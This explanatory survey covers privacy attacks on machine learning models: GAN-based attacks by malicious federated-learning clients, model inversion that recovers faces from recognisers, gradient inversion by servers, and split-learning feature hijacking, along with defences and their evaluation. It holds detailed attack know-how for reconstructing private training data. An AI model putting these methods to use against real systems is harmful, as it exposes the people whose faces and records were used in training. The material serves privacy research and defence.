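An attacker can learn how ages or incomes are distributed within a class of bank customers, even though such a class has no typical appearance. *Federated Learning for Tabular Data* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the client attack for this purpose. The adapted attack doesn't aim to reconstruct any individual customer's record.

In one test, two banks trained a model to predict which customers had taken a personal loan. The attacker held half of the 5,000 records, but only about 25 of its customers (1%) had taken a loan. Those borrowers' incomes ranged from about 50 to 150 in the dataset's units. After 1,000 rounds, the generated borrowers had incomes of about 100 to 200, which closely matched the incomes of borrowers in the full dataset.

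Another test had three clients and three types of worker, with the attacker holding no data on state servants. These are two of its results:

| State servants | Generated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary education | 64% | 58% |
| Higher education | 34% | 39% |
| Men per woman | 0.84 | About 0.3 |

The attack recovered the education levels fairly well but not the gender ratio. The education result is weaker evidence than the income result, because an attacker might have guessed similar figures from its own records.

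The attack works best on features that strongly affect the classifier's prediction. For the bank customers' age and income, its output was closer to the real distributions than the output of two GANs trained directly on the target data. It did worse on mortgages and family size, which had less influence on the prediction. Wu and colleagues suggest that banks could include more of these weak features to make the attack harder, but they did not test this.

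If fakes made up more than about 5% of the attacker's training data, the shared model would struggle to learn. Below that limit, the model's accuracy stayed above 97%, so the other banks would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Wu and colleagues describe the attacker's access as black-box, but the attacker copies the shared model's parameters into its discriminator, which requires white-box access in the usual sense.

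*GAN-Based Privacy Abuse Attack on Federated Learning in IoT Networks* (Hao, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack, carried out on traffic data from internet-connected devices and on MNIST. The attacker imitates other participants' data and then uses the imitations for poisoning, as in PoisonGAN.

### Anti-GAN

Zhang and Luo's defence, Anti-GAN, has the victim disguise its images before training. The victim uses a conditional GAN to make fakes that a classifier can learn from but a person can't easily recognise. It then blends each real image x with a fake x′ of the same class:

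$$\hat{x} = \mu x + (1-\mu)x'$$

Only the blended images enter federated training, so even an attacker who reproduces them perfectly gets a disguised picture. A larger μ keeps more of the real image, which improves accuracy but weakens the disguise.

Two changes to the GAN create the disguise. The discriminator compares low-level features extracted by an existing image classifier instead of the images themselves. The generator must also match a set level of variation in each 5 × 5 block of pixels, which fills plain areas with noise.

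Compared with training on real images, the full method reduced the shared model's accuracy on MNIST by 5%, and training on the fake images alone reduced it by 22.4%. Across different noise levels, the drop in accuracy stayed below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but grew with the noise on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and Luo tested Anti-GAN against an unusually strong attacker, whose GAN could train directly on the defender's disguised images. The attacker still recovered some recognisable digits from MNIST but almost nothing from CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to imitate even without the defence.

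The Anti-GAN experiments did not include faces, which could be the hardest case. A face recogniser needs the features that make a person identifiable, and Anti-GAN would have to hide many of those same features from people. Every client would also have to train its own GAN, which is a heavy workload for a phone.

### The maliciously curious client

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "maliciously curious" client that sabotages training to see other clients' data. The client subtracts one global model from the next to estimate the clients' combined gradient, then searches for images that would produce that gradient. It does not need a GAN, because an autoencoder trained beforehand keeps the search close to realistic images, as a GAN's generator does in other attacks.

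The client also sends harmful updates, such as its gradient with the sign reversed, because gradients reveal more about the training images while the model is still poor. GAN attacks, by contrast, need an accurate classifier to guide the generator. A defence that slows training could therefore hinder a GAN attack but help this attack.

In tests with ten clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Yue and colleagues found that some defences helped the attacker. Adding more noise for differential privacy sometimes made the reconstructions more accurate during the first 20 rounds. Several robust aggregation rules also helped the attacker, although the median hindered the attack in one test. In the worst cases, a badly chosen defence improved the reconstructed images by 10–15%.

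Reversing the gradient lowered the shared model's final accuracy on MNIST from 81.4% to 48.1%, a drop that any server that tests its model would notice. The reconstructions were small, rough images with recognisable shapes. Yue and colleagues expect the errors to grow with the number of clients.

### Many clients and secure aggregation

Averaging over more clients weakens the effect of the false label, just as it weakens poisoned updates. The 41-participant test doesn't show how much this matters, because its participants took turns. The attack failed in the test that averaged 20 clients' updates.

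The passive part of a GAN attack doesn't depend on how much weight the attacker's updates carry. If more clients make the shared model more accurate, it may also be a better discriminator for training the generator. But when many clients contribute to a class, the attacker can't tell whose data a generated image reflects. None of these experiments shows a client-side GAN attack working among thousands of clients.

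Secure aggregation uses cryptography so that the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates. This blocks mGAN-AI in the form tested, because that attack needs the victim's individual update. It does not stop a malicious client, because every client still receives the global model. Hitaj and colleagues made this point in 2017, and it also applies to cross-client GANs and the maliciously curious client.

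Secure aggregation can even protect the attacker, because a server that can't inspect individual updates can't look for signs that a client trained on mislabelled fakes. The three hospitals would have to choose between hiding their updates from the server and letting it check them for sabotage, unless they used a more elaborate protocol that allowed both.

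## How does a GAN recover a private input from a model's output?

In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues carried out the first model-inversion attack, on a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin, partly from genetic markers. They used the patient's other details to search for the markers most likely to have produced the model's output. A genetic marker has only a few possible values, so an attacker can try them all.

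Images have far too many possible values for that. Suppose someone steals the hospitals' face-recognition model f and wants to see patient 17. The obvious approach is to look for an image that the model assigns to that patient with a probability close to 1:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; -\log f(17 \mid x)$$

### Why a direct search finds noise

A 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about $10^{29{,}592}$ possible images. A recogniser with 1,000 classes returns 1,000 probabilities. If it rounds each to four decimal places, it has at most about $10^{4{,}000}$ different outputs, so on average more than $10^{25{,}000}$ images share each output, and nearly all of them look like static.

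Training does little to rule these images out. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) explain in *Plug & Play Attacks* that a classifier only needs to learn combinations of features that no other class shares, and it may ignore the rest of a person's appearance. Ordinary training also doesn't include static, so the model isn't trained to give it a low probability.

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues extended their attack to face recognisers by adjusting the pixels directly along the gradient. On shallow networks, this produced blurry faces that could still be identified more often than by chance. Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran the same kind of search against three deep networks in *The Secret Revealer* (2019). Each network assigned the resulting images to the intended person, but the images were meaningless patterns, and a separate classifier identified none of them correctly.

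### Searching only among faces

Zhang and colleagues solved this with the generative model-inversion attack (GMI), which searches only among images that a GAN can generate. The attacker needs white-box access to the target model and a set of public face photographs, which can be unlabeled and don't have to include anyone from the private training set.

In the first stage, the attacker trains a WGAN on the public faces, with one extra term that rewards the generator for

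$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2)) \rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert}\right]$$

where F stands for the target model's internal features. Without this term, the generator might produce faces that differ to a person but have nearly the same features in the target model, whose output would then give the search no direction.

In the second stage, the attacker holds the generator and critic fixed and looks for the latent vector

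$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \underbrace{-D(G(z))}_{\text{realism loss}} \; + \; \lambda\,\underbrace{\big(-\log f(c \mid G(z))\big)}_{\text{identity loss}}$$

for the target class c. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 100, so identity counts for much more than realism. Suppose one face has a critic score of 2 and a probability of 0.90 of being patient 17, while another has a score of 5 and a probability of 0.80. Their total losses are 8.5 and 17.3, so the search prefers the first face even though it looks less realistic. The attack runs 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

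The main test used CelebA, with 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people as the private training set and photographs of other people as the public data. A second classifier, which was 96% accurate on real photographs of the 1,000 people, judged the reconstructions. Attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions it identified as the intended person, was 28% for a VGG16 network, 44% for a ResNet-152 and 46% for face.evoLVe, then a state-of-the-art recogniser. The direct search scored 0% on all three. The improvement of "about 75%" in the paper's abstract refers to how often the right person was among the classifier's top five guesses, which rose from 1% to 76% on face.evoLVe.

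### A damaged photograph as a hint

Sometimes the attacker already has a blurred or partly covered photograph of the target, perhaps from a dataset that tried to protect people's anonymity. Zhang and colleagues then give the generator this photograph as an extra input. They compared GMI with inpainting, which fills in the missing parts using a GAN trained on public faces and never consults the target model. These are the attack accuracies on face.evoLVe:

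| Hint | Direct search | Inpainting | GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| Blurred photograph | 1% | 6% | 51% |
| Centre of the face covered | 12% | 34% | 82% |
| T-shaped mask over the identifying features | 11% | 20% | 64% |

The blurred photograph added only five points here, but 15 on VGG16, where the attack without a hint was weaker. The centre mask appears much more useful to the attacker, partly because much of the identity was still visible in the uncovered part, which can include the mouth. Inpainting alone reached 34%, so the gap between inpainting and GMI is the better measure of what the target model leaks.

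GMI doesn't need many public photographs. Cutting the public set from 1,000 people to 100 lowered accuracy by six or seven points in tests where the attacker had a hint. The kind of photograph matters more than the number. When the public faces came from PubFig83, a different collection with more sunglasses, accuracy on face.evoLVe fell from 77% to 56%. Rotating and cropping the faces to match raised it to 70%.

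### Teaching the GAN about the target

KEDMI, the attack in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, uses the target model much more than GMI does while training its GAN. The attacker runs every public photograph through the target and keeps the output probabilities as soft labels. If the target gives a stranger's photograph a probability of 0.6 for patient 17 and 0.3 for patient 4, the discriminator learns to predict those probabilities as well as to tell real from fake. This pushes the generator to preserve the features that the target uses to distinguish its classes. A further loss term rewards generated faces that the target assigns to one class with high confidence, as it would its own training photographs.

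KEDMI also replaces the single latent vector with a distribution. It draws $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where ε is random noise, and adjusts μ and σ until faces generated from z tend to be realistic and assigned to the target class. The attacker gets many pictures of the person, with different poses and expressions.

On VGG16, these changes raised attack accuracy from GMI's 21% to 72%. The soft labels alone raised it to 35% and the distribution alone to 47%. The 21% is lower than the 28% Zhang and colleagues reported for GMI, perhaps because the KEDMI experiments averaged five runs instead of keeping the best one. The gain depended on suitable public data. KEDMI's accuracy halved to 36% when the public faces came from FFHQ instead of CelebA.

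Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) developed the idea of a distribution further in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, using an objective that rewards both accuracy and variety. They tested the attack on chest X-rays as well as faces.

### A ready-made generator

Unlike KEDMI, the Plug & Play attack by Struppek and colleagues does not use the target model to train the GAN. It can use a published, pretrained StyleGAN2, so the attacker does not need a collection of face images, and one generator works against many targets. The attack still requires white-box access to the target model.

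It also changes the loss. The usual identity loss has a gradient of $f(c \mid x) - 1$ with respect to the target class's raw score. At a probability of 0.5 the gradient is −0.5, but at 0.99 it is only −0.01, so the search nearly stops once the model is confident, even if the face is wrong. Struppek and colleagues use the Poincaré distance instead:

$$d(u, v) = \text{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v\rVert_2^2}{(1 - \lVert u\rVert_2^2)(1 - \lVert v\rVert_2^2)}\right)$$

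Here u contains the model's raw scores, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, and v is 0.9999 at the target class and zero elsewhere. The denominator is tiny when u is near v, which keeps the gradient strong.

The attack generates 2,000 random faces and starts from the 200 that the target scores highest. During the search, it crops each face at random before the target scores it. Afterwards, it crops each finished face in 100 random ways and keeps the 50 faces whose scores stay highest across the crops. A face that scores well only in one exact position probably does so because of a quirk of the model.

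Struppek and colleagues compared four white-box attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs. Every attack used a GAN trained on FFHQ, whose photographs look quite different from FaceScrub's.

| Attack | Type of GAN | Extra training needed | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Simple | None | 13.1% |
| KEDMI | Simple, with soft labels | A new GAN for each target model | 5.7% |
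| Variational attack | StyleGAN2 | A new model for each class | 61.6% |
| Plug & Play | StyleGAN2 | None | 88.5% |

A better generator probably explains much of the improvement over GMI and KEDMI, but the variational attack used the same StyleGAN2 as Plug & Play. In a test on another network, switching to the usual loss lowered Plug & Play's accuracy from 94% to 76%, and skipping the final selection lowered it to 80%. With a generator trained on faces in artworks, the attack still reached 75% on FaceScrub but only 37% on CelebA.

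Two later attacks change where the attacker searches. PLG-MI trains a conditional GAN on public faces that the target model has labelled, so the attacker can search only among faces generated for one class. IF-GMI adjusts the outputs of the generator's intermediate layers as well as its latent vector, so it can find faces that no latent vector alone would produce.

### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who sees only confidence scores can still estimate the gradient by varying the latent vector, but a 1,500-step search over a 100-number vector would take 150,000 queries, which a careful operator might notice. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need fewer queries. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes attacks that train a surrogate and a generator together, and others that transfer the target's knowledge into the generator. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) describes RLBMI, in which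 a reinforcement-learning agent learns to move through the latent space.

Kahla and colleagues showed that inversion is possible even with labels alone. Their attack makes small changes to a candidate face and checks which ones change the predicted label. A face that is still labeled patient 17 after every small change is probably well inside that class, while one whose label often switches to patient 4 is near the boundary. The pattern of label changes indicates which way to move the candidate.

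### Diffusion models and stolen embeddings

Many face-recognition systems return an embedding instead of a class. An embedding is a list of numbers that is similar for different photographs of the same person. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attacker who has one stolen embedding and black-box access to the system that produced it. The attacker trains a model on public or synthetic faces, uses it to reconstruct the face from the stolen embedding, and then uses that face to get into the same system or a different one.

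*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) extends this to systems that use cryptography to protect the embedding. Its attack, PIPE, computes a substitute for the hidden embedding and uses it to guide a diffusion model. As with Plug & Play, the attacker can train the image model once and reuse it for each victim.

These attacks need queries and public faces, much as black-box GAN attacks do. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) reports that the latest methods of both kinds produce photorealistic faces that reliably pass face verification. A GAN therefore still seems good enough to get an attacker past a recogniser.

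PIPE counts as successful if the system accepts the reconstructed face as the original person. This is a sensible test for a break-in but a poor test of whether the attacker has learned what the person looks like, because a recogniser can accept a face that no human would.

### Do the faces show the right person?

Most studies of model inversion use a second classifier as the judge, trained on the same private photographs as the target. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that it often accepts faces of the wrong person. They showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, beside four real photographs of the target, and asked whether it was the same person. They did this for 27 combinations of attack, target and data, including these:

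| Attack | Private / public data | Accuracy, second classifier | Accuracy, Gemini | Good faces the classifier accepted | Bad faces the classifier accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | FaceScrub / FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub / art | 72.5% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA / CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA / FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% | 88.9% | 88.5% |
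| KEDMI | CelebA / CelebA | 73.1% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 69.8% |

KEDMI's two accuracies are close, but this is largely a coincidence, because the classifier accepted faces at nearly the same rate whether Gemini labeled them good or bad. If Gemini's labels are correct, the classifier's result for an individual face is almost worthless.

Ho and colleagues attribute the errors to adversarial features, patterns that push a classifier towards a class without making the image look like it. The search produces these patterns to push the target model towards the chosen class, and they also work on the second classifier because it was trained on the same task with the same photographs. To test this, they paired random FFHQ photographs with random FaceScrub identities. One classifier accepted 0.9% of these pairs, compared with 89.0% of the failed reconstructions. The comparison isn't quite fair, since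 a failed reconstruction may still have the target's hair or jaw, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Human judges gave a less extreme result. Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The second classifier accepted 43.7% of the faces that people had rejected, near the bottom of the 41–99% range found with Gemini's labels on undefended models. Gemini wrongly accepted 15.1% or 22.9%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. Published attack accuracies are therefore too high, but the size of the error depends on the judge, and 215 images are too few to determine it.

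The second classifier can also miss good reconstructions. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) judged the same reconstructions with the usual classifier and with one trained adversarially to rely on more visible features. Switching to the adversarially trained classifier lowered the measured attack accuracy from 82% to 46% for an undefended FaceScrub model, but raised it from 43% to 90% for a target model that had also been adversarially trained.

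### Defences, and attackers who adapt

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests any defence must reduce accuracy. If private features improve one model's predictions at least as much as another's for every class, the best possible attack on the first model recovers the distribution of those features at least as well as the best possible attack on the second. Hitaj and colleagues had similarly argued that an accurate model must reveal what distinguishes a class.

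The same objection to record-level differential privacy also holds here. On handwritten digits, GMI still outperformed inpainting at an ε of 0.1, and it sometimes did better at 0.1 than at 1.

Other defences change how the owner trains the model:

- **MID** limits the mutual information between the model's inputs and outputs, a measure of how much one reveals about the other.
- **BiDO** limits how strongly the internal features depend on the input, while keeping their link to the label.
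- **TL-DMI** trains only the later layers on private data and takes the earlier ones from a public model.
- **Negative label smoothing** uses training targets slightly above 1 for the correct class and slightly below 0 for the others.
- **Mixup**, originally a way to improve accuracy, trains on blends of two images with blended labels.
- **AT-AT** reverses adversarial training, so that the model relies more on patterns too faint for people to see.

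Smith and colleagues attacked all of these with Plug & Play, first in its standard form and then with a different loss and a learning rate ten times as high. The table gives results for ResNet-152, with attack accuracy measured on FaceScrub by the usual second classifier.

| Defence | Model's accuracy, FaceScrub / CelebA | Standard attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% / 84.5% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
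| MID | 95.0% / 80.2% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 92.0% / 74.7% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% / 81.4% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% / 80.5% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 97.1% / 89.9% | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% / 81.9% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Much of the apparent protection came from testing against a single fixed attack. Some of the adapted attack's extra successes could be false matches, but negative label smoothing also did worse on a separate measure. The FaceNet distance between reconstructed and real faces fell from 1.22 to 0.80, about the same as for an undefended model under the standard attack.

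MID seems to offer the best trade-off on FaceScrub, where it did not reduce accuracy. On CelebA, it lowered accuracy by four points and gave no protection. The best attack reached 78.1% against MID, compared with 69.5% against the undefended model.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, argue that MID and BiDO work for a different reason than their designers gave. When they tuned BiDO so that it actually reduced the dependence it is meant to limit, attack accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.5%. When they deleted more than 97% of the pixels in every training image, the attack still reached 59%, compared with 63% against an ordinary model of similar accuracy. In their view, the defences work by making the model rely more on faint patterns that help it classify but don't look like a face when reconstructed. This also explains how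 AT-AT can protect an accurate model despite the theorem, since the information an attacker recovers need not be visible to a person.

AT-AT makes a model easier to fool with tiny changes to an image. In *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), an undefended FaceScrub model kept 84.7% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the AT-AT model kept none. This may matter less in practice than it seems, because such a change is about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, and at the usual limit of eight steps the undefended models Torp and colleagues tested also had no accuracy left. The more serious drawback is that an owner could hardly combine AT-AT with adversarial training, which has the opposite effect on the model.

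Negative label smoothing has a more practical drawback. *Confidently Wrong* reports that the defended model gave strangers' faces an average top probability of 0.90, compared with 0.42 without the defence. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known people, it accepted 97.6% of strangers, up from 19.4%. At a hospital desk, it would match almost any visitor to some patient. This false confidence helps stop the attack, because the search reaches a high probability long before it reaches the right face. Softening the outputs of overconfident models, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84%. An attacker with white-box access could soften the outputs in the same way.

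*Confidently Wrong* recommends Mixup instead, which reduced Plug & Play's accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9% and lowered the model's own accuracy by 1.75 points. But these tests used the original attacks, and a month earlier Smith and colleagues had reached 90.6% against Mixup with the adapted attack. Their Mixup model was also easier to attack in the standard test, so stronger blending might resist the adapted attack better.

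The choice of judge also affects how defences compare. Ho and colleagues found that TL-DMI cut attack accuracy on a ResNet-101 from 84.7% to 34.2% when the second classifier judged the results, but only from 28.7% to 25.1% when Gemini did. Negative label smoothing cut the accuracy measured with Gemini to 10.5%, but only against the standard attack.

An owner who keeps the model private can also restrict its output. A check-in desk needs only a name, so hiding the confidence scores would not reduce its accuracy, and the attacker would have to use a label-only method. *Robust Privacy* makes the released prediction the same for all inputs close to the one submitted, so the attacker learns nothing from small changes to the input. Neither measure helps once someone has copied the model's parameters.

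## What does a GAN add when the attacker sees gradients or internal features?

The server in federated learning receives something an outsider never sees, a gradient computed directly from each client's private data. In gradient inversion, it searches for data that would have produced that gradient:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; d\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x),\, y),\; g\big)$$

Here g is the gradient the client sent, θ the model's parameters, and d a distance measure. Recovering the image is harder than finding the label y. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the label is easy to find because a single image usually gives the last layer a negative gradient only for the correct class.

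### When division is enough

The server can compute the input x directly, without a search, if the model's first layer is linear with a bias. Each neuron in that layer computes w·x + b. If δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output, the gradient is δx for the weights and δ for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x exactly, unless δ is zero.

Here are two invented records with three features each:

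| Batch | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight gradient ÷ bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) | (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) | −0.4 | (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) |
| B alone, (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) | (−0.08, −0.01, −0.05) | −0.1 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) |
| A and B together | (−0.16, −0.29, −0.25) | −0.5 | (0.32, 0.58, 0.50) |

The last row is a mixture of 80% A and 20% B and matches neither record. The server has access only to the mixture, so it can't determine how to separate the two records.

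### Why the search becomes ambiguous

Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, so the server has to search for an image whose gradient matches the one it received. More than one image may match, even when the gradient was computed from a single image. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work showing that two different inputs can have the same gradient, even in a large model.

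Batches make this worse, because the number of unknown pixels grows while the gradient stays the same size. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels therefore raises the bound sevenfold. Images with the same label are especially hard to separate. In one batch of four such images, a single image's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the whole batch's gradient, where 1 means the same direction. Gradients also become more alike as the model learns, so the attack works best early in training.

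In ordinary federated averaging, a client takes several training steps before it sends an update to the server. If a parameter falls from 0.50 to 0.44 in three steps, the server receives only the total change of −0.06, and the client computed the later gradients at parameter values the server never received. Guo and colleagues found that taking several local steps is enough by itself to give some protection against pixel-by-pixel searches.

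### Searching with a GAN

As in model inversion from outputs, a GAN lets the attacker search over latent vectors instead of pixels. Jeon and colleagues start with this search, then adjust the generator's parameters separately for each image, because no generator can reproduce every private image exactly. They tested the method on batches of four ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, with an untrained classifier and a StyleGAN2 trained on ImageNet.

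| What the attacker adjusts | Pixel accuracy (PSNR, higher is better) | Perceptual distance (LPIPS, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, without a GAN | 13.78 | 0.438 |
| Latent vectors | 14.27 | 0.323 |
| Parameters of an untrained generator | 14.70 | 0.512 |
| Latent vectors, then parameters | 15.58 | 0.302 |

The full method cut the squared pixel error by about a third. An untrained generator gave half of the improvement in PSNR, so some of the benefit comes from the network's structure rather than anything it learned about photographs. But the untrained generator's images were perceptually further from the originals than those made without a GAN.

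The advantage held for larger batches. With 32 images, the GAN did about as well as the pixel search did with four. *GIFD* (2023) points out that adapting a generator to every image takes a lot of memory and time, and instead searches the outputs of the generator's intermediate layers.

### Clipped, pruned and noisy gradients

Clients can degrade their gradients before sending them to the server. Li and colleagues designed generative gradient leakage (GGL) to attack these degraded gradients. The server estimates how the client changed the gradient, for example by counting the zero entries, and applies the same change to each candidate image's gradient before comparing the two. GGL searches only over the GAN's latent vectors.

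These are PSNR results for single images and an untrained classifier. Soteria is a defence that disturbs the gradient of one layer.

| Defence | Faces, GGL | Faces, best attack without a GAN | ImageNet, GGL | ImageNet, best attack without a GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 11.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Clipping | 11.2 | 12.7 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 11.1 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Soteria | 10.1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

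According to the paper's conclusion, all existing attacks fail under these defences, but one of those attacks beat GGL on both datasets when clients used clipping. Clipping shortens the gradient without changing its direction, and that attack compares only gradient directions.

Jeon and colleagues also found that a GAN helps with degraded gradients. When clients pruned 99% of the gradient's entries, the GAN-based method matched a pixel search on the full gradient. Strong noise removed most of the GAN's advantage.

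### Detail that the gradient does not contain

A generator always returns a complete picture, even when the gradient holds too little information to determine one. Under the defences, GGL recovered the person's gender, hair, skin colour and head position, but not the exact face. In one ImageNet test, the reconstruction left out a person who appeared with a Bernese mountain dog in the original. In another, the object faced a different way than in the original.

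Guo and colleagues found that searching the generator's latent space produced images similar in meaning to the originals but did not recover the originals. They also found that batch size, resolution and the model's training had no effect on the quality of the search. A larger batch should have blurred any detail that came from the gradient, so much of the picture probably comes from the generator and the label.

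Details that the generator adds can mislead anyone who acts on the reconstruction. Suppose a server reconstructs a patient's face from a pruned gradient and the generator fills in a realistic nose and jaw. The face could lead an investigator to the wrong person, and nothing in the image would show which features came from the generator, whereas a blurry reconstruction would at least look unreliable.

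The generator must also suit the kind of data being recovered. When Jeon and colleagues tried to recover faces with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the latent search failed completely. They showed that a server without suitable images could train a generator from gradients alone, which 200 clients sent over four rounds, but only for faces of 32 × 32 pixels.

### Denoising instead of generating

*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) cleans up the output of an existing attack. The attacker runs that attack on public images, collects about 100,000 pairs of originals and poor reconstructions, and trains a diffusion-based model to turn the reconstructions into the originals.

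Carletti and colleagues measured the results with DreamSim, a perceptual distance designed to match human judgement. For batches of 256 ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, GUIDE lowered the distance from 0.60 to 0.44. For batches of four, the distance fell to 0.40, so batch size made little difference. The cleaned images scored worse than the uncleaned ones on LPIPS, but they argue that LPIPS is a poor measure of privacy leaks, and their sample pictures support this.

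GUIDE's largest improvement on undefended updates was 46%, on batches of 16 faces after five local passes through the data. The attack it improved there already used a GAN to restore its images, so this is close to a direct comparison between a GAN and a diffusion model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GUIDE's model had trained on that attack's typical errors and the GAN had not. GUIDE can add plausible but false detail, since it moves each image towards what is common in the public data.

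### Reconstructions that can be checked

People can see whether a reconstructed face looks like a face, but they can't check a reconstructed row of ages, incomes and blood values by eye. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on tabular data that certifies its own results. It needs a malicious server, a linear first layer, and clients that send a single gradient and don't check the model they receive.

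The server gives many neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each responds only to records above a certain threshold. Suppose the neurons' weights use only the first feature of records A and B from the earlier example. A neuron with a threshold of 0.5 responds to B alone, and one with a threshold of 0 responds to both. If both neurons affect the loss equally, subtracting one neuron's gradient from the other's leaves (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing the weight difference by the bias difference gives A exactly.

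Earlier attacks used the same idea but had no way to determine whether a slice between two thresholds held one record or several. Diana and colleagues add an algebraic test that detects when a slice holds exactly one record, and the server keeps dividing the others. The attack needs no public data or generator.

### Text recovered by another client

In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues showed in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* that an ordinary client could recover other clients' sentences word for word. Like the maliciously curious client, the attacker gets the average gradient from successive global models. It removes its own share, works out which words occurred, builds candidate sentences, and checks whether each candidate's gradient is present in the average. It then subtracts the gradients of confirmed sentences and searches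 again for sentences that those gradients had hidden.

In one test with four clients, each holding 32 film-review sentences, the attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences on the first pass and another 49 after repeated subtraction. The search for candidate sentences uses a language model to favour fluent ones, much as a GAN favours realistic images. The attack still recovered 48 sentences without this preference, but none without the gradient's guidance on word order. The gradient therefore supplies the content, and the preference for fluent sentences only helps the search.

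The abstract reports 100% precision, meaning every sentence the attack returned was genuine. In a separate test on emails, precision fell to 80% at a length limit of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and to 67% at 96. Recovery also drops towards zero as the average covers more text, and the full attack works on only one family of language models. *MineGrad* (2026) describes a server that recovers words when clients train only a small set of added parameters, a common way to adapt large models.

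### Where a GAN still helps

The evidence that GANs help with gradient inversion comes from images, mostly in batches of one to 32. GANs help most with uniform images such as aligned faces, when the client has pruned or slightly perturbed the gradient and the attacker has a generator trained on similar images. For large batches of detailed photographs, the evidence is stronger for adding a denoiser to another attack. Exact methods work on tables and text without a GAN.

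Even the favourable cases are narrow, because Jeon and colleagues and Li and colleagues mainly attacked untrained classifiers. Guo and colleagues conclude that attacks using generators pose a minimal threat because they depend on many other factors. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, also consider gradient inversion a limited threat to practical systems, with or without a generator. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) attributes much of the generative attacks' strength to the attacker's extra data.

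### Hijacking a client's features

Split learning is a decentralised setting in which the client runs only the first layers of a model and sends their output, a set of internal features, to the server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns a gradient, which the client uses to update its own layers. The server never sees the client's layers, which was supposed to prevent inversion.

Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, showed that a malicious server can use the returned gradient to retrain the client's layers for its own purposes. Their feature-space hijacking attack works as follows, where h is the client's part of the model:

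1. The server trains an encoder e and a decoder r on public images, so that r(e(x)) is close to x.
2. It trains a discriminator D to distinguish the encoder's features from the client's.
3. Instead of the genuine gradient, it sends the client the gradient of log(1 − D(h(x))). By lowering this loss, the client learns to produce features that D mistakes for the encoder's.
4. Once the two kinds of features match, the server applies its decoder to the client's features and gets r(h(x)), an approximation of the private image.

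The client's network acts as the generator, with a private image as its input instead of a random vector. The server needs public images of the same kind, but doesn't need to know the client's architecture or even the model's task.

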